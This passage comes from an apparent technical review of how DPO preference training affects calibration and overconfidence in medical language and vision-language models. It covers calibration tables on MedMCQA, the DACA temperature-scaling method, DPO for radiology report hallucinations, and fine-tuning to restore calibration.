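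The log-ratio difference is how much the margin has grown since SFT, which is only 0.44 in the published figures. The published margin is therefore not the plain difference in log-probability on the validation pairs. It could be a per-token average, or it could come from other questions. If it is a per-token average and the answers are four tokens long, the odds for whole answers rose from about 1.5:1 to 8.7:1.

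### Why a wider margin does not prove overconfidence

The simplest explanation for the MedLLM result is sharpening. If DPO multiplied every difference in log-probability by 5.2, each option would keep its rank, so accuracy would stay the same, but the mean margin would rise from 0.10 to 0.54. Errors would also become sharper. If the SFT model wrongly favoured pulmonary embolism over aortic dissection by 1.5 to 1, the DPO model would favour it by 8.2 to 1.

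Rahman and colleagues also conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and added little knowledge. That fits a large change in margin and a small change in accuracy. Their claim that the objective predicts a separation of this size when β is 0.1 is less convincing, because the theory describes how the separation grows as β shrinks, and they trained with only one value of β.

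Sharpening becomes overconfidence only when confidence exceeds accuracy, and the published margin does not compare the two. It is compatible with either of two hypothetical cases on MedMCQA, where the SFT model's accuracy was 33.9%. If the model's mean confidence in its chosen option rose from 28% to 35% after DPO, its average confidence went from about 6 points too low to almost exactly right. If it rose from 40% to 55%, the model's overconfidence grew from about 6 points to 20.

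*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, similarly warns that a large gap between a model's first and second choices shows a clear preference but doesn't mean the first choice is correct. MedLLM's margin, by contrast, uses the answer key, so it can grow because the model has improved. This makes it even less suitable as a measure of overconfidence.

There is some reason to suspect that DPO made the model overconfident. SFT on MedMCQA ran for 8,000 steps of 32 questions, or about 1.4 passes through the 182,822 training questions, so the model had little opportunity to memorise them. Without memorisation, cross-entropy training tends to bring confidence close to accuracy. If the SFT model was well calibrated, a rise in mean confidence of more than the one-point gain in accuracy would have made it overconfident after DPO. Rahman and colleagues could check this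 without another experiment, because they chose each answer by comparing the options' probabilities, and ECE and the Brier score need only those probabilities and the answer key.

### Calibration on MedMCQA after each kind of training

Luo and colleagues measured both scores on MedMCQA for several general models. The most useful are three successive versions of Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B by applying SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Luo and colleagues also tested three versions of the older Llama-3-8B. They used the probability of the chosen option's letter as the confidence and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

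| Base model | Further training | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 0.149 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 0.162 | 0.244 |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-Instruct (instructions written by a language model) | 0.170 | 0.242 |
| Llama-3-8B | Repeated rounds of DPO | 0.233 | 0.272 |

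In the Tulu 3 sequence, ECE rose by 10 points after DPO, compared with a variation of about 1 point between splits. The Brier score became worse than 0.25, the score for a constant confidence of 50%. Luo and colleagues' reliability diagrams show that the calibration error is due to overconfidence. The RLVR stage changed almost nothing.

The Llama-3-8B rows show a similar difference but are weaker evidence. Different developers trained these models, and Luo and colleagues don't identify the SFT version, so the DPO model may not have started from it.

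This result seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' experiment, in which DPO lowered ECE. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Their model was already almost certain of its labels, while the Tulu 3 SFT model could still become more confident. Xie and colleagues also used preference pairs that rewarded right answers to the kinds of question they later tested, while Tulu 3's pairs came from general preference data, which helps less with medical exams.

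Repeated sampling might not have revealed this change, because the variety of Tulu 3's written answers did not shrink in Liu's test. A developer who checked only whether a model's answers still varied could wrongly conclude that DPO had not changed its confidence.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the same sequence of models on general trivia questions and counted the wrong answers to which each model gave a probability of at least 0.95. They report that SFT narrowed the range of likely answers, and that preference training then widened the margins and pushed more wrong answers to 0.95 or above. MedLLM lacks this measurement of margins on wrong answers.

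*TUR-DPO* (2026) found a small change in the opposite direction. Averaged over its tasks, ECE was 0.112 after SFT and 0.101 after standard DPO. However, the confidence scores came from verifiers and judges that assessed the output, not from the model's own option probabilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether DPO sharpens those probabilities.

### How DACA corrects confidence without labels

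Luo and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate a correction they call Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It builds on temperature scaling, a common form of post-hoc calibration, which divides a model's scores $g_i$ for the answer options by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

$$q_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{g_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The option with the highest score stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with lower confidence.

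Developers normally choose the temperature from questions with known answers. Mariya found that a single temperature fitted this way removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident models on medical exam questions. But doctors have to supply the answers, and reliable labels for real diagnoses are slow and expensive to collect. DACA replaces the labels with the probabilities of the pre-trained model, the version that existed before SFT and DPO, which is usually better calibrated. It works as follows:

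1. Give the same unlabelled questions to the pre-trained and post-trained models, and record the probability that each assigns to every option.
2. Keep only the questions on which both models favour the same option.
3. On those questions, find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's.
4. Apply that temperature to every new question.

For the third step, Luo and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If $p_i(x)$ is the pre-trained model's probability for option $i$ on question $x$, the temperature is

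$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0} \sum_{x \in \text{agreed}} \sum_i p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x;\tau)}$$

Suppose a question has only two options, dissection and embolism. The post-trained model assigns 0.97 to dissection, and the pre-trained model assigns it 0.75. The log-odds are 3.48 and 1.10, so a temperature of 3.16 makes them match. On a new two-option question, the same temperature would lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.67. In practice, DACA fits one temperature to many questions, so it matches the two models' confidence only on average.

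The second step keeps the questions that the pre-trained and post-trained models answer identically, because on these the models are either both right or both wrong. If the pre-trained model is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 0.75, the post-trained model's identical answers to those questions are also right about 75% of the time.

This reasoning fails when the models disagree. Suppose the pre-trained model gives dissection a probability of 0.40 and the post-trained model gives it 0.90. The pre-trained model favoured the other option, and further training may have changed that preference for good reason. No temperature can lower the favoured of two options below 0.50, so matching 0.40 as closely as possible means raising the temperature without limit. With enough such questions, the fitted temperature would make the post-trained model underconfident on all questions.

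Luo and colleagues present a proof that, for any number of options, the best temperature is infinite whenever the pre-trained model gives the newer model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is not always true with four options, because the best temperature can be finite if the pre-trained model strongly favours an option that the newer model ranks a close second. The error does not undermine the method, since the probabilities of a rejected answer are still a poor guide to the accuracy of a new one.

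### ECE before and after DACA

DACA nearly removed the difference between the Tulu 3 versions on MedMCQA:

| Training | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO probably mainly made the model's probabilities too extreme, because its Brier score became almost identical to the SFT model's after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it barely changes which answers have the highest confidence. If DPO had made the model much less accurate, or much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, its Brier score should therefore have stayed higher than the SFT model's. However, a gain in accuracy could have cancelled a loss in separation, and the results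 don't include the accuracy or AUROC for each stage that would be needed to check.

For the Llama-3-8B model with repeated DPO, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.233 to 0.069. DACA also did about as well as temperature scaling fitted with the correct answers. On MedMCQA, DACA lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 0.218 to 0.039, while Luo and colleagues got 0.041 when they fitted the temperature with those answers.

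The two models can have different architectures. DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B as the pre-trained model, and to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B, which was less well calibrated. A hospital could therefore correct a model whose pre-trained version is unavailable, if it can read the model's option probabilities.

DACA leaves out the questions on which later training changed the model's answer. This is its weak point for a medical model, because those questions include much of what the model learned from its medical data. DACA assumes that a temperature fitted to the other questions will suit these too. If medical training made the model especially overconfident about its new answers, DACA would correct too little of that overconfidence.

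Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted in one domain does not generalise to others. Results in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* support a milder version of this claim. The researchers fitted temperatures on a labelled mixture of MedMCQA and two general benchmarks. For the DPO-trained Olmo 2, ECE fell from 0.156 to 0.067 on the same mixture, but only from 0.133 to 0.116 on school science questions. Vicuna, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, improved more on the science questions, where its ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022. A hospital would do best to fit the temperature to its own cases, which is easier with DACA because DACA does not require labels.

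Luo and colleagues also found that, after DACA, answers above any given confidence threshold were more often right. This is useful, but it does not mean that the model became better at identifying its errors. At a temperature of 3.16, the confidence of the answer in the example drops from 0.97 to 0.75, so it falls below a threshold of 0.90 and goes to a doctor. Fewer answers pass, and those that do are the ones with the highest confidence. The hospital could have got nearly the same result by raising the threshold on the original scores.

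### The missing before-and-after study of a clinical model

No published study appears to report ECE or a Brier score for a medical model after SFT and again after DPO. Tulu 3 comes closest, but it is a general model trained on general preferences. MedLLM is a medical model trained with SFT and then DPO, but its developers did not measure calibration.

Liu and colleagues used one SFT model for infertility care as the reference for the later training stages, so measuring confidence as well would have shown how those stages changed it. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured confidence on medical image questions and found an average ECE of 0.443 for LLaVA-1.5-med-7B, a medical model, and 0.277 for Molmo-7B, a general one. The paper suggests that medical SFT may harm calibration, but these are different models rather than one model before and after medical SFT.

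A direct test would train two copies of a single medical SFT model for the same amount of computing time, one with DPO and the other with more SFT on the preferred answers. The SFT copy matters because *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that gains from DPO were often indistinguishable from those of matched SFT. Without that copy, researchers could mistake the effect of extra training for an effect of the rejected answers.

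The researchers would then test all three models in the same way and report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and the number of wrong answers with confidence above 0.90. They would also repeat the DPO run at several values of β to test whether sharpening is the cause. If it is, confidence should rise further above accuracy as β gets smaller.

Fitting a separate temperature to each model would show whether temperature scaling could repair any harm from DPO. If the DPO model's Brier score then matched the SFT model's, as in Tulu 3, a hospital could easily repair the damage this way. If the score stayed worse, DPO would have made the model less accurate or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which changing the temperature can't fix.

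The test set must also be large enough. If 20% of the model's answers switch between right and wrong after DPO, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 4.3 points on Savage and colleagues' 410-question exam test and about 1.4 points on MedMCQA's 4,183 questions. The smaller set could detect a 10-point rise in overconfidence like Tulu 3's, but not a rise of 2 or 3 points.

Exam questions would be the easiest first test, but each has one right answer and usually includes every fact needed to find it. Real cases often lack a fact needed to decide the answer, so a second test on patient records from a hospital that supplied no training data would show whether the exam result holds in clinical use.

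## Radiology reports and medical images: DPO against unsupported statements

Researchers can read the probability a model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice exam question, but a radiology report has no fixed options, and its reader usually sees no probabilities. If a model writes that a chest X-ray shows a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the sentence sounds certain whatever probability the model assigned to it. If nothing in the image supports the finding, the claim is far more confident than the evidence allows.

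A probability score may not capture this. Suppose that 30% of patients have an effusion, and a model ignores the image and assigns every patient a probability of 0.30 for a sentence reporting one. If it writes reports by sampling from its probabilities, about 30 of every 100 reports will mention an effusion, and only about 9 of those 30 patients will have one. The model's probability is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who believes the sentence will be wrong about 21 times out of 30. A model can also assign a high token probability to "Heart size is unchanged" without having an earlier scan to compare, because the phrase is so common in radiology reports.

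Measurements on medical images suggest that checking an answer against the image provides information that the model's confidence does not. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* combined a model's confidence with signals from a hallucination detector that checks answers against the image. This improved both calibration and AUROC, most of all on open-ended questions. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) asked vision-language models about brain MRI scans and found a mean stated confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 on wrong answers. A comparison between a medical model and its base model suggested that medical training improved tumour detection without making stated confidence more reliable.

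### Hallucinated references to earlier scans

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was apparently the first study to use DPO on a medical vision-language model. It targeted one kind of unsupported statement, references to earlier exams. The model was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an earlier one, so the model learned to write such comparisons too, although it never saw the earlier scan. About half of its reports mentioned an earlier exam.

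To make preference pairs, the researchers took 20,000 training reports that contained the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 edit them line by line. GPT-4 kept lines that didn't refer to an earlier scan. Of the lines that did, it rewrote those that also described the current scan and marked the rest for deletion. For example, it changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". The edited report was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one, which gave 19,806 usable pairs. The comparisons in the original reports were presumably true when the radiologists wrote them, but they are unsupported when they come from a model that cannot see the earlier scan.

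Most lines in a rejected report are unobjectionable, so Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving them less weight. They replaced the log-probability of a report in the DPO loss with a weighted sum over its lines $y_i$:

$$f(y) = \sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for lines that GPT-4 rewrote or deleted and for their rewritten versions, and $\gamma$ for all other lines. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives standard DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the unedited lines. The risk that standard DPO will harshly penalise unedited lines is smaller than Banerjee and colleagues suggest, because a line that follows the same text in both reports contributes equally to both sides of the loss and cancels out. Only unedited lines after the first edit can be affected.

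They trained with β at 0.1 and also ran SFT on the edited reports. The table gives results for 1,383 test studies, whose reference reports GPT-4 had edited in the same way. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the clinical content matches the reference, and higher is better. RadCliQ combines several measures to approximate radiologists' judgement, and lower is better. For the last column, a radiologist or radiology resident reviewed 33 of the studies without knowing which model had written each report.

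| Training | Lines per report mentioning an earlier scan | Reports with at least one | RadGraph-F1 | RadCliQ | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.192 | 1.378 | 64% |
| SFT | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.252 | 1.001 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.193 | 1.285 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.176 | 1.362 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.195 | 1.316 | 70% |

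DPO cut the number of unwanted lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while SFT hardly changed it. But SFT had by far the best clinical accuracy, and the DPO version with the fewest unwanted lines had the most reports with major errors (28 of 33, compared with 21 for the starting model).

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss is necessary to suppress these references, because SFT on the same edited reports did not. Their data suggest a simpler explanation, that SFT failed because its training reports still contained many of the references. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of them, leaving an average of 1.17 such lines per edited report, and the SFT model wrote 1.28 per report. DPO, by contrast, could learn from the difference between the edited reports and the originals, which averaged 2.95. SFT might also have worked if the editing had removed more of the references.

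The study did not measure confidence, and its preference pairs do not train the model to express uncertainty, because "Consolidation is present" is stated with as much certainty as "Consolidation has worsened". At least 60% of the reports from every version of the model still contained a major error, so stopping one kind of unsupported statement did not make the rest of the report trustworthy.

### Nine DPO variants compared with SFT

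Later methods targeted errors in interpreting images more generally. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* compared nine of them on two medical models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. The researchers drew 10,000 examples from each model's training data and used them for both SFT and DPO. Five of the methods contrast two texts, such as a reference answer and a version with hallucinations inserted by GPT-4o. Two keep the answer the same and contrast the original image with a noisy one, which trains the model to assign the answer a lower probability when the image doesn't show the evidence. The other two combine both approaches.

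The tests covered three sets of questions about images (VQA-RAD and SLAKE for radiology, PathVQA for pathology), 164 captions from the medical exam-preparation platform AMBOSS, and 1,031 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. For captions and reports, GPT-4o checked each fact in the reference text against the model's output. Completeness is roughly the percentage of these facts that the output supports, with half credit for partial support. Contradiction is the percentage that it contradicts.

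| Measure | Model | Before | SFT | Range of the nine DPO variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions, accuracy | LLaVA-Med | 38.7 | 41.0 | 39.0 to 42.0 |
| | HuatuoGPT-Vision | 49.1 | 51.9 | 49.6 to 53.2 |
| Captions, contradiction | LLaVA-Med | 19.6 | 20.4 | 9.4 to 21.2 |
| | HuatuoGPT-Vision | 29.6 | 27.2 | 24.7 to 28.8 |
| Reports, completeness | LLaVA-Med | 15.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 to 18.3 |
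| | HuatuoGPT-Vision | 21.8 | 21.9 | 21.5 to 22.8 |
| Reports, contradiction | LLaVA-Med | 11.9 | 13.6 | 11.0 to 13.6 |
| | HuatuoGPT-Vision | 23.1 | 22.8 | 21.6 to 25.1 |

Every variant improved accuracy on the image questions, but only three of the nine beat SFT on LLaVA-Med and only four did on HuatuoGPT-Vision. The plain contrast with GPT-4o's hallucinated answers was the only variant to beat SFT on both models. Training LLaVA-Med longer with this variant lowered its accuracy from about 42% after two passes through the data to 35% after five, while accuracy with SFT stayed at 41% to 42%.

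Contrasting clean and noisy images gave the lowest contradiction score for captions, 9.4. This variant halved the number of facts LLaVA-Med contradicted, while completeness fell only from 9.1 to 8.2. These results are consistent with a more cautious model, but the variant did not make the model cautious in general. On chest X-ray reports, it lowered completeness from 15.8 to 12.2 and raised contradiction slightly. The contradiction score is also based on the facts in the reference, so it misses invented findings that the reference doesn't address.

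A physician and a medical student then reviewed 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. Before further training, 33 of the 40 reports contained a severe misreading of the image. This fell to 31 after SFT and 23 after DPO with hallucinated answers, but minor misreadings rose from 6 to 14 with DPO. Only two DPO reports had neither kind of misreading, compared with one before further training.

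Some of the remaining errors may be partly justified. The reviewers counted it as an error when a report named only the right lung and the reference named the right lower lobe. The reports contained 9 such errors before further training, 22 after DPO and 24 after SFT. A model that can't tell which lobe is affected ought to name only the lung. But the study has no confidence scores, so it can't show whether the reports became vaguer only where the models were unsure or everywhere.

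The researchers next built pairs around four errors they had seen often: the wrong type of scan, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and too broad a location. GPT-4o changed only the relevant words in the reference answer, for example "right" to "left". For the image version, the rejected image was a real scan that differed in the same respect. The best version scored 45.6% on the image questions, 6.9 percentage points above the original LLaVA-Med, 4.6 above SFT and 3.6 above the best of the nine earlier variants.

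This is the benchmark's strongest result for DPO, but it covers only one model and the image questions, not the reports. The researchers do not report an SFT run on the preferred answers from the new pairs, so better-chosen examples could explain some of the gain. Accuracy on questions about side or position rose from 26.6% to about 36%, but most answers were still wrong.

### Preference pairs that reward style

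Medical developers often save money by using the SFT reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, argue that training on such pairs rewards style. Reference answers tend to be short and structured, while the model's answers are long and explanatory. The DPO loss scores each answer as a whole, so a model can lower the loss by imitating the references' length and format without correcting the medical error. In their experiment, the model ranked more preference pairs correctly and its answers shrank to the length of the references, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

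This matters for overconfidence because an answer's style includes how sure it sounds. If the references state findings flatly and the model's own answers add that more imaging may be necessary, training on these pairs will teach the model to drop the caveat. In one of the study's examples, a model correctly explained that the corners between the diaphragm and the ribs looked normal on an X-ray. After DPO, it answered only "No", which was wrong and gave the reader no sign of doubt.

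The researchers also compared how much three training methods raised the probability of medical words in the same chest X-ray reports. DPO raised it the most in 14% of reports, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A medical variant of DPO called MMedPO did so in 27%, and their own method, FIRE-MPO, in 59%. They conclude that DPO places little reward on medical words. The figures don't quite show that, because they only rank the three methods against each other and don't measure how much of DPO's reward goes to medical words.

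FIRE-MPO starts from the model's own answer. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4o-mini or Gemini replaces only the wrong words, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer. If the answer is right, it is the preferred answer, and the rejected version contains a plausible error. For example, "The opacity is in the left lower lobe" might be paired with the same sentence about the right lower lobe. The loss counts only the words that differ, and a separate penalty keeps the model's other token probabilities close to the reference model's.

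To isolate the effect of style, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-Vision on three kinds of pairs with the same loss:

| Preference pairs | SLAKE accuracy | VQA-RAD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer preferred to the model's own | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Both answers in the reference's short style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both answers in the model's style, only the decisive words changed | 63.6% | 58.1% |

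Giving both answers the same style helped on both tests, which supports the argument about style. The model's own style was not always best, since on VQA-RAD, where answers are short, it raised the score by less than one point, while the short style raised it by almost four.

The full method raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's average over all tests from 61.2 to 69.7, compared with 64.5 for DPO. The model's score for chest X-ray reports rose from 71.6 to 80.7 with the full method, but only to 71.7 with DPO. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model, the full method raised the average from 63.2 to 67.4, while DPO lowered it slightly. The improvement on reports depended on the penalty, without which HuatuoGPT-Vision scored only 58.4. The study does not compare FIRE-MPO with further SFT, which had matched most DPO variants in the benchmark.

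FIRE-MPO also includes a step meant to stop the model from guessing. A segmentation model finds the part of the image that the question is about, and the researchers cover it with noise. They then reverse the preference pair for the noisy image, so that the model learns to prefer the wrong answer. This penalises correct answers given without evidence, but it is an odd way to teach calibration, because a radiologist who couldn't see the lesion would say so, and the pair doesn't include that answer. With enough training, the model could become confident in the wrong answer rather than unsure. The step had little effect, raising the average from 69.3 to 69.7 and lowering the report score by about one point. The researchers did not measure confidence. A useful test would check whether the model's confidence falls when noise hides the lesion.

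### Calibration after DPO on chest X-rays

A model can make fewer unsupported statements without becoming better calibrated. As with exam answers, its overconfidence falls only if the share of reported findings that are correct rises by more than its confidence in them does.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO*, trained a small vision-language model on chest X-ray questions, first with SFT and then with DPO, which raised accuracy from 73.2% to 79.7%. After SFT, the model's wrong answers about abnormalities had higher token probabilities than its average answer, so using them as rejected answers targets confident errors. But Liang and colleagues also made pairs from right answers with a probability below about 0.74, which teaches the model to be more confident where it had been unsure. They say that their method improves calibration, but they show probabilities only for answers that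 were wrong after SFT and right after DPO, where high confidence is appropriate. It is therefore unknown whether the model became less confident in the 20% of answers it still got wrong.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, which comes closest to the missing study of a medical model's calibration before and after DPO. They trained separate copies of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with SFT and with DPO, so their results don't show what DPO does to a model that has just been through SFT. In each preference pair, one report mentioned a pleural effusion and the other left it out, and the X-ray's label determined which was preferred. They measured the model's confidence that an effusion was present as the probability, implied by the DPO loss, that the report mentioning it was the better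 one.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.238 | 0.138 | 0.108 to 0.171 |
| After SFT | 0.233 | 0.127 | 0.100 to 0.164 |
| After DPO | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.158 to 0.209 |

DPO improved the Brier score but worsened ECE, probably because the model got much better at separating patients with and without an effusion while its probabilities moved further from the observed frequencies. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the result as overconfidence, which they call slight for their own variant of DPO. The increase in ECE is uncertain because the intervals overlap a little.

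MedGemma's reported starting Brier score of 0.238 does not match the published formula. The formula subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so a copy of that model with no DPO training would get a probability of 0.5 for every image and a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers must therefore have calculated the reported score in some other way. The probability also describes a choice between two prepared reports, not the model's confidence in a sentence it writes itself.

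A lower ECE did not always mean a better model, either. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed 30% of the true mentions of effusion from the training data, ECE after DPO was 0.154 instead of 0.184, but the Brier score worsened to 0.182.

Real reports have similar gaps, which makes unsupported statements hard to count. Of 32 X-rays in which at least one of two radiologists saw an enlarged heart, 14 had original reports that didn't mention it. If a model's report mentioned it in those cases, the statement might appear unsupported even though the finding was really there.

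The reports can also be too certain. A radiologist checked 20 of the study's preference pairs in which the original report documented the finding, and judged the preferred report clinically correct in 14. The radiologist attributed the problem to certainty copied from the original report, whose author had probably also seen side views. The model sees a single frontal image, so DPO on such pairs rewards it for sounding more certain than that image justifies. None of these studies used DPO to teach a model to express doubt in its reports, although *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model's stated confidence.

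## Changes to DPO training that correct confidence

Standard DPO changes a model's confidence only as a side effect of favouring one answer over another. Researchers have tried to correct that confidence by fine-tuning on exam questions after DPO, by adding preference pairs that contain stated confidence scores (CDPO), and by adding a calibration term to the DPO loss (CATTO). They trained only general models. Medical questions made up part of the data in the fine-tuning study and a small part of the tests for CDPO, but CATTO was not tested on medical questions.

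### Fine-tuning on exam questions after DPO

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* traces the overconfidence of DPO-trained models to preference collapse, in which a model favours an answer more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The left side is the preferred answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, and the right side is the probability that a person prefers that answer. If 70% of doctors prefer answer A to answer B, but the model gives A 99% of the combined probability, the model's preference has collapsed. Sharpening during DPO causes this collapse. The paper also reports that the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions outside the preference data, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

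The four models in the study had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.142 and 0.201. But the researchers chose them because they were badly calibrated, and found that Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often preference training harms calibration.

The remedy is ordinary SFT on multiple-choice questions, with the loss computed only on the answer letter:

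$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This loss corrects confident errors much more strongly than it reinforces confident right answers. Suppose a patient has an aortic dissection, but the model assigns 0.95 to pulmonary embolism and 0.03 to dissection. Cross-entropy training changes each answer's score in proportion to the gap between its probability and its target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It therefore lowers the embolism score in proportion to 0.95 and raises the dissection score in proportion to 0.97. If the model had assigned 0.95 to dissection, training would raise that score only in proportion to 0.05. Consistent with this, the paper reports that fine-tuning greatly reduced overconfidence on wrong answers and slightly raised confidence on right ones.

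The same loss also undoes sharpening. In the earlier example, where 70% of similar patients had disease A, it would lower a confidence of 0.9999 in A towards 0.70.

The researchers trained each model for five passes over 3,000 questions from MedMCQA, the general exam benchmark MMLU and the school science benchmark OpenBookQA. They tested on 2,000 other questions from the same mixture. The regularised version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a calibration term. Three of the four models had gone through DPO. The fourth, Vicuna, is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned without DPO on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. According to the paper's main text, Vicuna was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the appendix describes only this fine-tuning, so preference training may not explain Vicuna's poor calibration.

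| Measure | Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on answers | Regularised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Tulu 3 | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| | Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| | Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Accuracy | Tulu 3 | 62.3% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| | Olmo 2 | 62.1% | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
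| | Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |
| | Vicuna | 43.4% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning on answers gave the lowest ECE for every model. According to the paper's main text, this is because the models learn facts, for example that polysaccharides rarely provoke antibodies, which answers a MedMCQA question. The appendix contradicts this, saying that the models learn patterns that affect confidence, not knowledge. The appendix's explanation is more convincing because accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points.

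The correction also carried over to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the training mixture. Olmo 2's ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.023 and Mistral-7B's from 0.132 to 0.042, both much lower than with temperature scaling. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling were about equal for Tulu 3, and temperature scaling was slightly better for Vicuna. Fine-tuning did not clearly undo the benefits of preference training. When GPT-4 compared chat answers from before and after fine-tuning, it preferred the three fine-tuned DPO models' answers between 47% and 62% of the time.

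### Is there an accuracy above which calibration is impossible?

The paper divides models into two regimes by comparing their accuracy with that of a target model, defined as the most accurate model possible with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target is "calibratable": training could bring its ECE to zero without lowering its accuracy. A model more accurate than the target is "non-calibratable", because no model at that accuracy has an ECE of zero. The paper places DPO-trained models in the calibratable regime and says the regularised version moves them out of it, which would explain its higher ECE.

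However, a model can be both highly accurate and calibrated. If it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE is zero, whatever that accuracy is. The paper's bounds also assume a model that can represent any probability distribution. On exam questions, such a model could be right every time with a confidence of 1, which would put the threshold at 100%. For a real network, the threshold would depend on what training can achieve, and the paper leaves its value open.

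The regularised version was meant to limit the damage in the non-calibratable regime. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D\big(p(x), \text{conf}(x)\big)$$

where $\text{conf}(x)$ contains the model's probabilities for the options, $p(x)$ contains the target probabilities, and $D$ is the mean squared difference between them. Training repeats two steps. It first groups the questions by the model's confidence and calculates the accuracy of each group. It then pulls the confidence of the chosen answers towards that accuracy. If answers with a confidence of about 0.95 are right 75% of the time, their target becomes 0.75.

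This term did little to improve calibration. For three of the four models, ECE was almost the same with the term (λ = 1) as without it (λ = 0), but accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower. Tulu 3, for example, had an ECE of 0.090 and an accuracy of 83.4% with the term, and 0.088 and 89.6% without it. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%. This may be because the targets come from the training questions. As the model memorises these questions, its accuracy on them rises, and the targets become too high for new ones.

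The accuracy figures need checking. Without the term, Mistral-7B reached 90.9% on the mixture, about what Gemini 2.5 scored on MedMCQA in the study by Boie and colleagues. Yet on ARC-Challenge, the regularised Mistral-7B scored only 77.7%, up from 75.7% before fine-tuning. A large gain on the training mixture alone may mean that the training data included some test questions or close copies of them. The results for fine-tuning on answers look more plausible because accuracy barely changed.

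### The order of training in medicine

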